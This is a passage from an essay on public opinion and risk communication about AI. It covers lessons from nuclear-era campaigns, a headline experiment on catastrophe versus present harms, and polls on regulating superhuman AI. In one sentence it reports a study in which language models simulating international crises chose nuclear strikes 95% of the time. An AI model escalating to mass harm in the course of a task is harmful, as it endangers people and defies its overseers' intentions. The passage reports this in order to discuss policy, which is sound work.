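This seems to contradict Boyer, who thought that the atomic scientists' campaign had backfired. But most of the studies concerned personal risks, often to health, and measured the results fairly soon. Someone who is afraid of cancer can stop smoking, but an individual can't make a treaty with China, and the people who watched "The Day After" in 1983 came away feeling less able to prevent a war. In a typical experiment, people also don't hear a rival message that uses the same fear to recommend something else. The atomic scientists competed every day with people who argued that the danger of the bomb was a reason to build more of them.

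Another common complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that are already happening. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) similarly argues that researchers and policymakers have become fixated on AI launching a nuclear attack and neglect more likely threats. It discusses a King's College London study in which language models playing out international crises resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time.

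In a 2025 paper, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public from AI's present harms. They ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in all. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Throughout, participants were more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence that people can worry about both at once. It does not show that legislators can attend to both, since a parliament has limited time to pass laws. The experiments are also limited because reading a few headlines is very different from years of news coverage.

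### What the polls can show

Polls generally find support for strict rules. In 2024 researchers at the University of Maryland briefed more than 3,000 American voters on AI proposals, with arguments for and against, before asking for their views. About three-quarters favoured an international agency to regulate large AI projects. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults in which 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. In Britain, a YouGov poll for ControlAI early in 2025 found that 60% would outlaw AI smarter than humans, and that 9% trusted the heads of technology companies to act in the public interest when discussing regulation.

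Two of these polls were conducted for groups that campaign for such rules, and the wording may have raised support, since few people would say they want AI that nobody has shown to be safe. The Maryland survey is better evidence because its participants first read the arguments against the rules. The British figure of 9% suggests that the public can accept the warnings while distrusting the executives who give them, so accusing those executives of self-interest may discredit the warnings less than the companies' critics expect.

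People's answers also depend on which trade-offs a poll leaves out. In 2025 Gallup found that about 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety even if AI developed more slowly. In the same survey, nearly as many thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. People can easily want both until a treaty makes them choose. Americans gave similarly mixed answers after Hiroshima, when a majority favoured a world government and a larger majority had wanted to keep the secret of the bomb.

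Wide public support doesn't mean that a government will act, either. In 1982 about three-quarters of Americans backed a nuclear freeze, and two years later they re-elected the president who opposed it. Most voters cared more about other issues, and voters today probably think even less about AI treaties. Unlike the people in these studies, officials have secret intelligence, answer to allies and companies, and have to guess what a rival will do next. All of these polls were of people in the United States or Britain, so they aren't evidence about the Chinese government, which would also have to sign the treaty.
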